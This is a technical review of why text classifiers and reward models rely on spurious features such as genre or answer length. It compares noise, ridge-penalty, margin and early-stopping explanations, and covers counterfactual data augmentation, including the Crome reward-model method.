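The next question is whether a different label would also have changed the spurious feature. If so, one has to compare the label noise with the spurious noise, as in the model of Ye and colleagues. If the label and the spurious feature only share a cause, one can ignore label noise, at least with plenty of data, and focus on how accurately the model extracts the causal features. In the anticausal setting, how closely those features follow the label also matters.

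Sentiment labels from outside annotators are easy to place in the causal setting, because the tweet or review exists before anyone labels it and an edited text could have received a different label. The label also can't have caused the word "horror" to appear in the text. Disagreement among the annotators is label noise, which should reduce accuracy without making the model rely more on genre. The case is more complicated if the annotators know things that aren't in the text. Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiologist's report, which may be based on blood tests as well as the scan.

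Natural language inference (NLI) is different, because in its best-known datasets the label came before part of the text. Workers were given a sentence and wrote three more: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one, called neutral, that does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that many workers used shortcuts. They added words such as "no" or "never" to contradict a sentence, and often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", to write a neutral one. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentences got 67 per cent of the labels right in the SNLI dataset and about 53 per cent in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35 per cent.

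In such a sentence, the word "never" and the actual contradiction between the two sentences are both effects of the label, as in the version of Ye and colleagues' model where both features depend on the label. The noise on the causal side is then the share of cases where a worker failed to write the kind of sentence requested. The noise on the spurious side is how unreliably each shortcut goes with its label. It is high for a single word, because none of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions in MultiNLI occurs in more than 8 per cent of them. But many weak cues together can still predict the label well, as the 67 per cent on SNLI shows.

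*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers which see only the second sentence also do well on NLI data written by language models. But the causal diagram depends on how the data were collected, not just on the task. If annotators had judged existing pairs of sentences, NLI would be a causal task. Jin and colleagues make the same point about question answering, where workers wrote questions about a given passage for some datasets, while other datasets started from real search queries.

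The diagram is most open to dispute for reviews labeled with the reviewer's own star rating. Jin and colleagues classify this task as anticausal because the reviewer's sentiment causes the text. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu and Jin (2023) point out that some people decide on a rating and then justify it, while others write down the good and bad points first and then choose a rating based on them.

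Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell the two apart using the psychological finding that people who judge an experience quickly give most weight to its most intense moment and its end. They counted a review as sentiment-first if its rating was closer to the average of its most intense sentence and its last one, and as text-first if it was closer to the average of all its sentences. They classed 44 per cent of Yelp reviews, 46 per cent of Amazon reviews and 61 per cent of phone app reviews as sentiment-first. This evidence is indirect, because Lyu and colleagues couldn't ask the reviewers, and the rule puts every review into one group or the other however small the difference. Still, the results make it doubtful that a single diagram fits a whole dataset.

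Part of the disagreement is about what the label means. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation between two students about handwritten digits. One cites the view that the task is anticausal, because the writer had a digit in mind before drawing it. The other replies that the task is causal, because the model learns to predict what human annotators say when they look at the image. Similarly, the label of a film review can stand for what the reviewer felt or for what a reader would conclude from the text.

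CAD complicates this further because, however the original reviews were labeled, the workers who revised them received the new label first and wrote text to fit it. In a CAD dataset built on annotated tweets, half the examples would therefore be text-first and half label-first.

For sentiment, measurement noise on the praise shifts weight to genre under either of Kaushik and colleagues' diagrams, so the choice between them matters less than it might seem. The diagrams have different implications for a model that reads the praise perfectly. Such a model should ignore genre only if the text produces the label.

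## Calculating what counterfactual edits change

The formulas so far describe models trained on original reviews. Kaushik and colleagues give two interpretations of what happens when editors add revised copies, one for each of their causal diagrams. In both, the edits disconnect the verdict from the genre, but the editor has to do something different in each.

### Two readings of an edit

In the causal setting, an edit is an intervention on the praise, x1, that removes the arrow from budget to praise. Genre and verdict were connected only through budget and praise, so the edit disconnects ("d-separates") them. In the numerator of w2, Cov(x2, y) and C are then both zero, so the weight on genre is zero however noisy the model's measurement of the praise is.

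In the anticausal setting, the experiment's designers intervene on the label by telling the editor which opinion the review must express. This cuts the arrow from the budget to the opinion. The editor then simulates the review that the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged. Opinion and genre are again unconnected, so genre gets no weight.

The second reading is harder for the editor to satisfy, because "everything else" includes how the reviewer expresses an opinion. If someone who loves a film writes three dry sentences about it, the edited review should be three dry sentences of complaint. An editor who writes a furious rant instead has changed how opinions are expressed in text, which is the relation the model is meant to learn. Under the first reading, the rant is harmless as long as its label follows from the text in the usual way.

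Neither reading fits CAD exactly. Kaushik and colleagues note that the edits are not a random intervention, since each review appears with two values of the praise, one from the dataset and one from the editor. The original reviews therefore keep their correlation between genre and verdict, the revised reviews have the opposite correlation, and the two correlations cancel only if they balance.

### Edits remove the spurious weight but not the noise

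The weights and accuracies for the worked example in the rest of this section are new calculations based on the model of Kaushik and colleagues, who do not work out any mixtures of originals and revisions. All constants and variances, including the noise variance s, equal 1.

Suppose that a revision changes the praise from x1 to −x1, keeps the genre x2, and is labeled according to the new praise. The model's measurement of the new praise has a fresh error with the same variance. Praise and genre have a covariance of 1 in the originals and −1 in the revisions, so pooling equal numbers of each gives a covariance of zero. The weight on praise then rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and the weight on genre falls from 0.20 to 0.

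The weight on praise is still well below its true value of 1. It equals V1/(V1 + s), the usual attenuation for a single noisy feature. The edits remove the reason to use genre as a substitute for praise, but they don't reduce the noise, because a sarcastic "brilliant" is as hard to read in a revised review as in an original one. In a new domain where genre and praise are unrelated, the edits reduce the mean squared error from 1.76 to 1.67. Reading the praise perfectly would reduce it to 1.00, so the edits remove only about an eighth of the extra error that the noise causes.

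The anticausal version gives a similar result. With measurement noise of variance 1 on the praise, balanced edits change the weights from (0.45, 0.18) to (0.50, 0).

Real editors will not reverse the original sentiment at exactly equal strength. If they write praise twice as strong as the complaints it replaces, so that x1 becomes −2x1, the weights are (0.83, −0.04). If their edits are half as strong as the original, the weights are (0.55, 0.06). Strong edits reduce the attenuation because they make the praise vary more while the noise stays the same. But 0.83 suits only a mixture that includes these strong edits, and for ordinary reviews with the same noise, the best weight without genre is still 0.67.

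### The share of revisions

Let r be the share of revisions in the training data. The pooled covariance of praise and genre is then 1 − 2r, and the weight on genre is

w2 = (1 − 2r) / [6 − (1 − 2r)²]

| Share of revisions | Weight on praise | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0.60 | −0.20 |

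With one revision for every three originals, the weight on genre falls by a little more than half. Someone with only that many revisions could count each one three times in training. This balances revisions and originals again, but the estimates then depend heavily on a small number of edited texts. They could instead drop the originals that have no revised copy.

If editors gave each revised review a random amount of praise, praise and genre would be uncorrelated in the revisions, but this wouldn't cancel their correlation in the originals. An equal mixture of originals and random revisions would give (0.65, 0.09), the same as a quarter of mirrored revisions. The weight on genre would reach zero only if the originals were removed. Flipping the label is therefore more efficient than randomising it if the originals stay in the training set.

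A model trained on revisions alone should learn the spurious relation backwards, with a weight of −0.20 on genre, so it should do better on revised reviews than on originals. Kaushik and colleagues report the accuracies needed to check this. They trained classifiers on original reviews, on their revisions, or on both, and tested each one on original reviews and their revised copies. The first two columns of figures below show how often the prediction and the verdict have the same sign in the worked example.

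| Training data | Example, originals | Example, revisions | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 73.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Revisions | 70.6 | 73.9 | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 73.2 | 73.2 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The SVM shows the predicted reversal. When trained on originals, its accuracy on revisions is close to chance, and when trained on revisions, it does badly on originals. Training on both nearly closes the gap. Doubling the number of originals without adding revisions raises its accuracy on revisions to only 54.3 per cent, so the improvement doesn't come from the amount of data. Naive Bayes behaves much like the SVM. After training on revisions alone, its accuracy is 50.9 per cent on originals and 88.7 per cent on revisions.

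The gaps are about ten times as large as those in the example, though, and adding more noise to the same model would not reproduce the SVM's results. At s = 6, a model trained on originals would be right on exactly half the revisions, which is close to the SVM's 51.0 per cent, but it would be right on only 67 per cent of originals. A model trained on both would get 63 per cent on each, whereas the SVM trained on both gets more than 83 per cent on each. One likely reason is that an SVM can use thousands of words, and many unedited words each carry a little information about the verdict. Another likely reason is that the revisions helped the SVM learn which words express sentiment. The revisions would then have reduced the noise as well as the correlation, and the two-feature model does not include that reduction in noise.

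BERT's gaps are much smaller, at 5 points after training on originals and 10 after training on revisions. This may be because pretraining had already taught it to recognize praise fairly well, so it relied less on a substitute.

The reversal is good evidence that these classifiers use features the editors did not change, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason. In the anticausal setting, even a model that measures the praise without noise puts some weight on genre. A classifier could also learn to use genre words because of chance correlations in the 1,707 reviews.

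### Edits that change the spurious feature too

So far the revisions have left x2 unchanged. Suppose editors also tone down the genre vocabulary when they rewrite the verdict, so that x2 is half as large in every revision. The covariance is then 1 in the originals and −0.5 in the revisions, so the two no longer cancel. The weights are (0.66, 0.07), which leaves the weight on genre at about a third of its original value.

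If editors delete the genre vocabulary, the weights are (0.64, 0.18), hardly better than the (0.60, 0.20) without edits. The gain is small because revisions without "horror" provide no counterexamples to the originals, in which the word still goes with complaints. If editors reverse the genre along with the verdict, by turning a bad horror film into a good romance, the weights stay at (0.60, 0.20).

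A side effect can also depend on the direction of the edit. Adding praise might lengthen a review, and removing it might shorten the review. Let x2 now stand for length, and suppose that each edit moves x2 by a quarter as much as x1. The weights are then (0.65, 0.10). If each edit moves x2 by half as much as x1, the weights are (0.60, 0.20) again, because x2 already changes with x1 at that rate in the originals and the revisions add more examples of the same pattern.

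Anyone who commissions edits can check for this without fitting a model. They can measure length, genre words or any other suspect feature in each original and its revision, and see whether it changes along with the label. The check covers only the features someone thinks to measure, and it does not detect the opposite fault, where edits miss some of the causal features.

### Causal edits and tied pairs in reward models

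Side effects of this kind are a practical problem when training reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers or to choose among several answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers are usually longer, it may learn to reward length.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses a form of counterfactual augmentation. The method starts with about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers so that one attribute gets better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The reward model trains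 on the original and the rewritten answer as a pair, with the better one marked.

These rewrites often have side effects. A clearer answer may also be longer, and a reward model trained on the pair could learn to prefer clarity or length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and place them under an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses that question, so they label the pair a tie. The two answers still differ in length and style, but the model is no longer trained to prefer one over the other for those differences. During training, a second term in the loss function pushes the scores of tied answers closer together.

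The worked example shows why this helps if x1 is now the difference in quality between two answers and x2 is the difference in length. In the case above where side effects cancel the whole benefit of the edits, the weights are 0.60 on quality and 0.20 on length. Adding an equal number of ties, in which x1 is zero and x2 varies as before, lowers the weight on length to 0.09 and raises the weight on quality to 0.64, provided that the model detects without noise that both answers are irrelevant. If it measures their quality with the usual noise, the weights are 0.47 on quality and 0.13 on length, so the ties also reduce sensitivity to quality.

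Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. They tested all three on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, on RewardBench and on reWordBench. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes the RewardBench examples in ways that mostly keep their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or putting spaces around punctuation. reWordBench had not been released, so they rebuilt it from its published description. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly, with Gemma-2-9B-IT as the underlying model.

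| Method | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome did slightly worse on the kind of data it was trained on and better elsewhere, much like the first classifiers trained on CAD. On RewardBench, most of its gain over RRM came from safety (87.1 against 74.7 per cent) and reasoning (94.4 against 87.3). But in a version of the models that scores each answer separately, Crome scored lower than RRM on the harder chat questions (65.8 against 69.2 per cent). Crome had a smaller effect on a chatbot's final answers. When the reward models chose among 32 candidate answers, attacks that tried to elicit harmful content succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with Crome and 41.7 per cent with RRM.

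Crome's training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original, so comparing it with the standard model mixes the effect of the edits with the effect of more data. RRM used a similar amount of data, so it is the fairer comparison. Some of the gain might still come from information about answer quality that Gemini added through its edits. With a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome scored 85.2 per cent on RewardBench and 67.9 per cent on reWordBench, lower than with Gemini but still ahead of RRM.

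Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version on the causal edits alone. Every version with tied pairs had a better average on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the edits had side effects. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties paired the better answer with a version of the worse one, rewritten to match the better answer's content but keep its own style.

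For a simpler case with ideal edits, they prove that the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. It therefore supports the causal edits but not the ties, which are needed because real edits break this assumption.

### Changing the spurious features and keeping the label

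The opposite approach is to disturb the spurious features and leave the causal features and the label unchanged. In the worked example, adding random noise of variance 1 to the genre vocabulary during training changes the weights from (0.60, 0.20) to (0.63, 0.13). Replacing the genre of every review with a random one gives (0.67, 0), the same weights as balanced edits. The praise is still noisy, and its weight is still attenuated.

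*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach in general. Its main condition is outcome invariance, meaning that the true function from features to outcome gives the same result before and after the change. Rotating a photograph of a cat by ten degrees meets this condition because the photograph still shows a cat. Akbar and colleagues show that under this condition, the augmented data have the same distribution as data from a soft intervention, which changes the process that produces a variable without fixing its value. In the film example, it would be as if studios had chosen the genre partly at random.

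They then study a linear model with normally distributed variables in which hidden causes affect both the features and the outcome. The worked example fits this model, because the reading error e has the same role as a hidden cause. It is part of the reading x1 + e, and it is also part of what remains of the verdict once one subtracts that reading. Their Theorem 3 says that with unlimited data, adding random noise in directions that don't affect the outcome never moves the weights further from the true effects than ordinary regression does. (They measure the distance by the difference in predictions that it causes.)

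The theorem also states when the augmentation makes no difference, but that part appears to be wrong. The printed condition depends on whether the noise disturbs features that covary with the unexplained part of the outcome. In the worked example, genre has no such covariance, so noise on genre should change nothing. But direct calculation shows that the weights improve from (0.60, 0.20) to (0.63, 0.13). The inequality in the proof implies instead that the augmentation helps whenever it disturbs the features in a direction where ordinary regression has the weights wrong. Genre meets this condition because its weight should be zero, but ordinary regression gives it 0.20. The apparent error does not affect the claim that the augmentation never does harm.

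In their simulations, Akbar and colleagues used 32 features and 2,048 examples. They added noise in all 31 directions that leave the outcome unchanged, which they could do only because they knew the true function. Ordinary regression got worse as the hidden causes became stronger, and augmentation brought the estimates closer to the truth. Stronger noise generally helped more. Results were similar with a random selection of about two thirds of these directions, as if they knew only some of the features that don't matter. They kept the dataset the same size throughout, so the improvement can't come from extra examples.

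They also used recordings from an optical device whose screen shows nine-pixel images while a sensor measures the light. A hidden control changes two lamps, one affecting the recorded image and the other affecting the sensor. Error is scaled so that 0 means the estimate matches the true relationship and 1 means it reflects only the hidden cause. Ordinary regression had an average error of 0.83 over 12 datasets. Shuffling the pixels reduced the error much more than adding random noise to the images did, to 0.51 compared with 0.71.

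Theorem 3 compares weights with true effects, so it does not guarantee better predictions in domains where genre and praise are still correlated. Akbar and colleagues also leave open what happens when outcome invariance holds only roughly. The worked example suggests that this matters. If a careless paraphrase adds noise of variance 1 to the praise as well as to the genre, the weights become (0.45, 0.18), and the weight on genre is 40 per cent of the weight on praise, up from 33 per cent without augmentation.

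### Choosing between the two

An editor has to know what makes a label correct in order to flip it, whereas keeping the label while changing other things requires knowing what can change without affecting it. At least some of those changes must alter the spurious features.

In film reviews, causal features are easier to edit than spurious ones. Most people can make a review positive, but few could list the irrelevant words that a classifier relies on. Balanced edits deal with such words without anyone having to identify them. Spurious features are often easier to edit in photographs, since software can rotate an image or change its colours, whereas turning a cat into a convincing dog takes much more work. Akbar and colleagues suggest using every available change that preserves the outcome, in the hope that some affect spurious features.

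Flipped copies should be used alongside their originals, because each group cancels the other's correlation, whereas randomised copies should replace the originals. Keeping the originals and adding an equal number of copies with a random genre gives weights of (0.65, 0.09), which leaves nearly half the weight on genre.

Combining the two makes sense when the edits have side effects that editors can't avoid, as with clarity and length. But the added examples must deserve the same label. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase meant to change only the style of an answer may change its content too. Moving both answers to an unrelated question avoids that risk because nobody rewrites them.

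## Deciding whether a trained network behaves as if its causal features were noisy

The calculations so far require a random error between the praise in a review and the praise that reaches the model. A computer reads every word exactly, so Kaushik and colleagues rely on an analogy between noise and imperfectly learned features, which they don't derive. A network could behave as if its causal features were noisy because it had too few training examples or because it learned poor features. Linear regression lets us test whether having too few examples is enough to cause this behavior.

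### Small samples without a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study inputs with a causal part and a spurious part, each of d numbers. The label is a weighted sum of the causal numbers plus label noise, and the model receives every number exactly. If there are at least as many examples as features, least squares normally has a unique solution, which equals the true weights plus a term that depends on the label noise and averages to zero. The expected weight on the spurious part is therefore zero. A particular training set will still give genre some weight by chance, but that weight has no tendency to follow the correlation in the training data. Too little data therefore does not by itself produce the effect that Kaushik and colleagues need.

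To measure how much a model uses the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli swap the causal part. In a photograph of a boat on blue water, for example, they would replace the boat with a randomly chosen object and keep the water. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output for the new picture and the label of the original. It is zero if the model ignores the background. C already stands for the covariance of praise and genre, so their measure is called "reliance" here. In the film example, reliance is the weight on genre times the covariance of genre and verdict. That covariance is 1 in the worked example, so reliance equals the weight on genre.

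### A penalty on large weights acts like noise

Researchers often add a ridge penalty to least squares. The model then minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This limits overfitting, but it also makes reliance positive. Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli says that in large problems, where the number of examples n is proportional to the number of features, reliance is close to what one would get from the weights

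w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ

Here Σ is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, θ contains the true weights and I is the identity matrix. The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]

The trace is roughly the number of features that vary by much more than the penalty. When n is far larger than that number, the right-hand side is close to zero and τ is close to λ. With fewer examples, τ is larger than λ.

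The comparison of this result with measurement noise, and the figures for film reviews in the rest of this section, are new calculations that do not appear in Bombari and Mondelli. Suppose we add independent noise of variance τ to every feature and fit a model without a penalty. The noise adds τ to each variance, so Σ becomes Σ + τI, but it doesn't change the covariances with the label, Σθ. Least squares then gives (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ, the same weights as the model with a penalty. In this sense, a model with a penalty behaves as if all its features were noisy.

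In the worked example, τ = 1 gives a weight of 0.625 on praise and 0.125 on genre. Noise of variance 1 on praise alone gave 0.60 and 0.20. The penalty moves less weight to genre because it also acts like noise on genre.

The size of this difference depends on the scale of the features. If the genre vocabulary varied ten times as widely, the same penalty would act like noise on genre with a hundredth of the variance, and the result would be almost identical to that of noise on praise alone. So the model of Kaushik and colleagues fits best when the spurious feature varies widely and the causal one varies little.

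The next table shows how τ depends on the amount of data when there are many independent pairs of features like praise and genre, and the praise in only one pair affects the verdict.

| Examples per feature | τ with λ near 0 | Weights | τ with λ = 0.5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | (0.50, 0.13) | 2.62 | (0.40, 0.13) |
| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.76 | (0.68, 0.11) |
| 10 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.54 | (0.75, 0.10) |
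| without limit | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.76, 0.10) |

With a fixed penalty, extra data reduces the weight on genre only a little. Without a penalty, the weight disappears once there are more examples than features. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the smallest weights that do, which has the same effect as a penalty. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses such a case without noise, where the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. If the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, the smallest weights that fit it are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s.

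A penalty and real noise affect error on new text differently. When praise is misread, giving it less weight is correct, but the misreadings still cause errors. A penalty makes the model give praise too little weight even though praise is measured correctly. With τ = 1, the penalized model's mean squared error is 1.31 where genre and praise are unrelated, and balanced counterfactual edits reduce this to 1.22 by changing the weights to (0.67, 0). The lowest possible error is 1.00, so the edits remove nearly 30 per cent of the excess. With real reading errors of variance 1, they removed about an eighth.

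### Why people choose a penalty that increases reliance

Setting the penalty to zero would avoid this kind of reliance, but a small penalty usually improves predictions on the original kind of data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that as the penalty grows from zero, the error on that data first falls, while reliance rises. With enough examples per feature, reliance is still rising at the penalty that minimizes this error. Their proof assumes that the causal features are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance.

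Label noise can therefore affect the weights indirectly. In the causal setting with a common cause, it had no effect on them when data were unlimited. With limited data, a noisier label makes overfitting worse and so justifies a larger penalty. In the worked example with ten examples per feature, the best effective penalty is about 0.11, which puts a weight of 0.03 on genre. If the variance of the label noise rises from 1 to 4, the best effective penalty rises to about 0.45 and the weight on genre to 0.09. Tuning a classifier on held-out film reviews would therefore make it rely more on genre when the labels are noisier.

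Bombari and Mondelli checked their results on three kinds of data:

- On artificial data with 400 causal and 400 spurious features, reliance was close to zero for very small penalties, peaked at a λ of about 1 and then fell, because a very large penalty shrinks every weight. Around λ = 0.1, the in-domain error was falling while reliance was rising.
- On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, coloured so that colour usually matched the digit, the pattern was the same but reliance peaked at a λ of about 10.
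- On photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they treated the central square as the causal part and the border as the spurious part. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the border and kept λ at 1. Reliance fell and the in-domain error rose.

The photographs show the trade-off that Kaushik and colleagues expect from noise on spurious features. But the centre of the picture need not have been noisy, since the penalty alone could explain the original reliance.

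### How far the comparison extends to networks

Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer neural network on the coloured digits and the photographs. Unlike linear regression, it relied on the spurious part even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a random-features model, a network in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the last layer is trained. If it has many more parameters than examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty, even when λ is zero. This built-in penalty is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, and it grows with the curvature of the activation function, which is applied to each unit's output.

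With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a tanh activation function, the built-in penalty was about 0.05, and the model showed clear reliance. With a nearly linear activation function, the penalty was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero. So learning from limited data can act like noise in this kind of network, as Kaushik and colleagues suggest. Unlike the effect of measurement error, this effect shrinks as the data grow.

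The first classifiers trained on CAD fit this theory to different degrees. An SVM over word counts is a linear model whose training favours small weights, and the 1,707 reviews contain far more distinct words than there are reviews. The comparison is therefore plausible, although an SVM doesn't minimise squared error. BERT fits less well because its first layers change in training and it starts from features learned on other text. We can't tell from either theorem how noisy those features are, or whether BERT represents praise less clearly than genre.

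### Reliance on a spurious feature when the causal one is perfect

Several other explanations assume that the causal feature is noise-free and determines the label exactly. They are based on the margin of a training example, which is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer. When a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, training it with the usual logistic loss moves it towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

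Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why such a classifier would use a spurious feature it doesn't need. They divide the data into a majority, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority, where it disagrees. They find that fitting larger datasets takes larger weights, perhaps because they contain more hard examples. Classifying every example by the causal features therefore takes large weights. Smaller weights can be enough if the classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority and the causal features for the few exceptions.

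They call this a geometric skew. Let R be the size of the causal weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√R and at most 1/R − 1. With R = 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, which is enough to cancel a margin of 1 when the feature changes sign. With R = 0.9, it is at most 0.11. In an experiment, they added a binary feature to handwritten digits, increased its correlation with the label in the training data, and reversed that correlation in the test data. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the training correlation grew.

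Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which arises because training stops before the weights settle. Gradient descent first increases the weight on anything correlated with the label. Later steps correct this, but slowly, because the logistic loss has very small gradients once most answers are right. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the causal ones falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

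To isolate this skew, they made two copies of each image, one where the added feature matched the label and one where it did not. They then repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every non-matching copy. Repeating an image changes neither the hardest examples nor the max-margin solution, so there was no geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the added feature, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

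CAD should reduce both skews even if the causal features have no noise. The statistical skew disappears because genre agrees with the verdict in only half the examples. The geometric skew disappears only if the two halves are equally hard to classify. Revised reviews may be easier, since an SVM trained and tested on them did better than one trained and tested on originals. Most of the examples where genre disagrees with the verdict are revisions, so a network could still rely somewhat on genre even if the edits were perfectly balanced.

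### The margin argument and its critics

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a simple example where the preference for large margins does serious harm. Each input contains a causal feature, which is the label itself; a spurious feature, which is ten times as large and matches the label 90 per cent of the time; and 298 random numbers. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. It got fewer than 40 per cent right on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

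The classifier used the large spurious feature for most examples, because a small weight on it produces a large margin. It then memorised the exceptions using the random columns. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the causal one if the exceptions are few, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough random columns. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are examples.

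To fix this, they change the loss so that it stops rewarding margins beyond a certain size. In their linear example, a classifier with equal margins on all data points must use the causal feature alone. They tested four such losses on real data, including CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.1 per cent with the ordinary loss to between 67.8 and 69.9 per cent, averaged over two runs. Fixed noise in the causal feature does not easily explain this gain, because the text and labels stayed the same and only the loss changed.

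The margin argument predicts a similar gain from CAD, because a feature that fails on half the examples leaves too many exceptions to memorise. It also predicts that the edits will add little for a model that already has equal margins. Puli and colleagues did not test this.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are only part of the cause. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the spurious feature matches the label. Trained with squared error, the network gives a cluster's direction the weight

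πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m its distance from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. (The formula assumes that the clusters lie in perpendicular directions.) If v is zero, the share cancels out and frequent clusters have no advantage. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 90 per cent of the data gets about five times the weight of one with 10 per cent. Strong control of the margins doesn't remove this imbalance, because it only brings the solution closer to that of squared error.

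The variance v takes the same place in the formula as the effective penalty or the variance of measurement noise. So this reply to the margin argument brings back something like noise, though it comes from ordinary variation among examples rather than from measurement error.

The penalty and the margin argument both depend on a preference for small weights. In the example from Puli and colleagues, a model fitted with unpenalised squared error does not rely on the spurious feature. With an effective penalty of 1, the spurious feature contributes 0.58 to the output when it is positive, and the causal feature contributes 0.27.

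### Networks that learn their own features

These linear examples leave out the possibility that the causal feature is harder to learn. For instance, whether "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad" is positive depends on the combination of the adjective and the presence or absence of "not", so neither is enough on its own. This is an XOR rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network that has to learn such a rule from clean inputs and correct labels when a simple spurious feature is also present.

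They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. If the share of exceptions is small enough, the spurious feature then suppresses learning of the rule. After training that would have been long enough to learn the rule without the spurious feature, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the exceptions. In simulations with a larger share of exceptions, some units of the network learned the rule later, but others kept the spurious feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that spurious weights persist after a network has learned the causal feature with confidence.

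Balanced edits raise the share of exceptions to one half, which removes the correlation and leaves the network no shortcut to learn, so this account also predicts a gain from CAD. It resembles the remark by Kaushik and colleagues about imperfect features, but the mechanism differs. In the noise account, genre improves the best possible prediction, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar's network could predict perfectly without the spurious feature.

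### Observations that would separate the explanations

All these accounts predict that balanced edits reduce reliance on genre, so a gain from CAD doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ more for a model trained on original reviews. For the simple causal models, the table gives the expected change in the weight on genre relative to the weight on praise.

| Change in training | Noise in the causal feature | Ridge penalty | Max-margin solution | Training stopped early |
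|---|---|---|---|---|
| More original reviews | No change | Falls to the level set by λ | May fall as exceptions become too many to memorise | No change |
| Weaker penalty | Stays above zero | Falls towards zero | Little change | Little change |
| Repeating the existing exceptions | Falls | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Loss that favours equal margins | Stays above zero | Stays above zero | Falls, to zero in the simplest case | Falls |
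| Adding a perfect measure of praise | Falls to zero | Stays above zero | Can stay above zero | Stays above zero |

Repeating exceptions, such as favourable reviews of horror films, takes the least work of these tests because it needs no new text. It works only for a model that doesn't fit every training example, because one that does may reach the same solution however the examples are weighted. Puli and colleagues note that dropping some of the majority examples can change the max-margin solution when reweighting can't, but it leaves less training data and so increases overfitting.

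Training the SVM on twice as many original reviews barely raised its accuracy on revised ones. Fixed noise in the causal features would produce this result, but so could a preference for small weights, because even the larger set probably had fewer reviews than distinct words.

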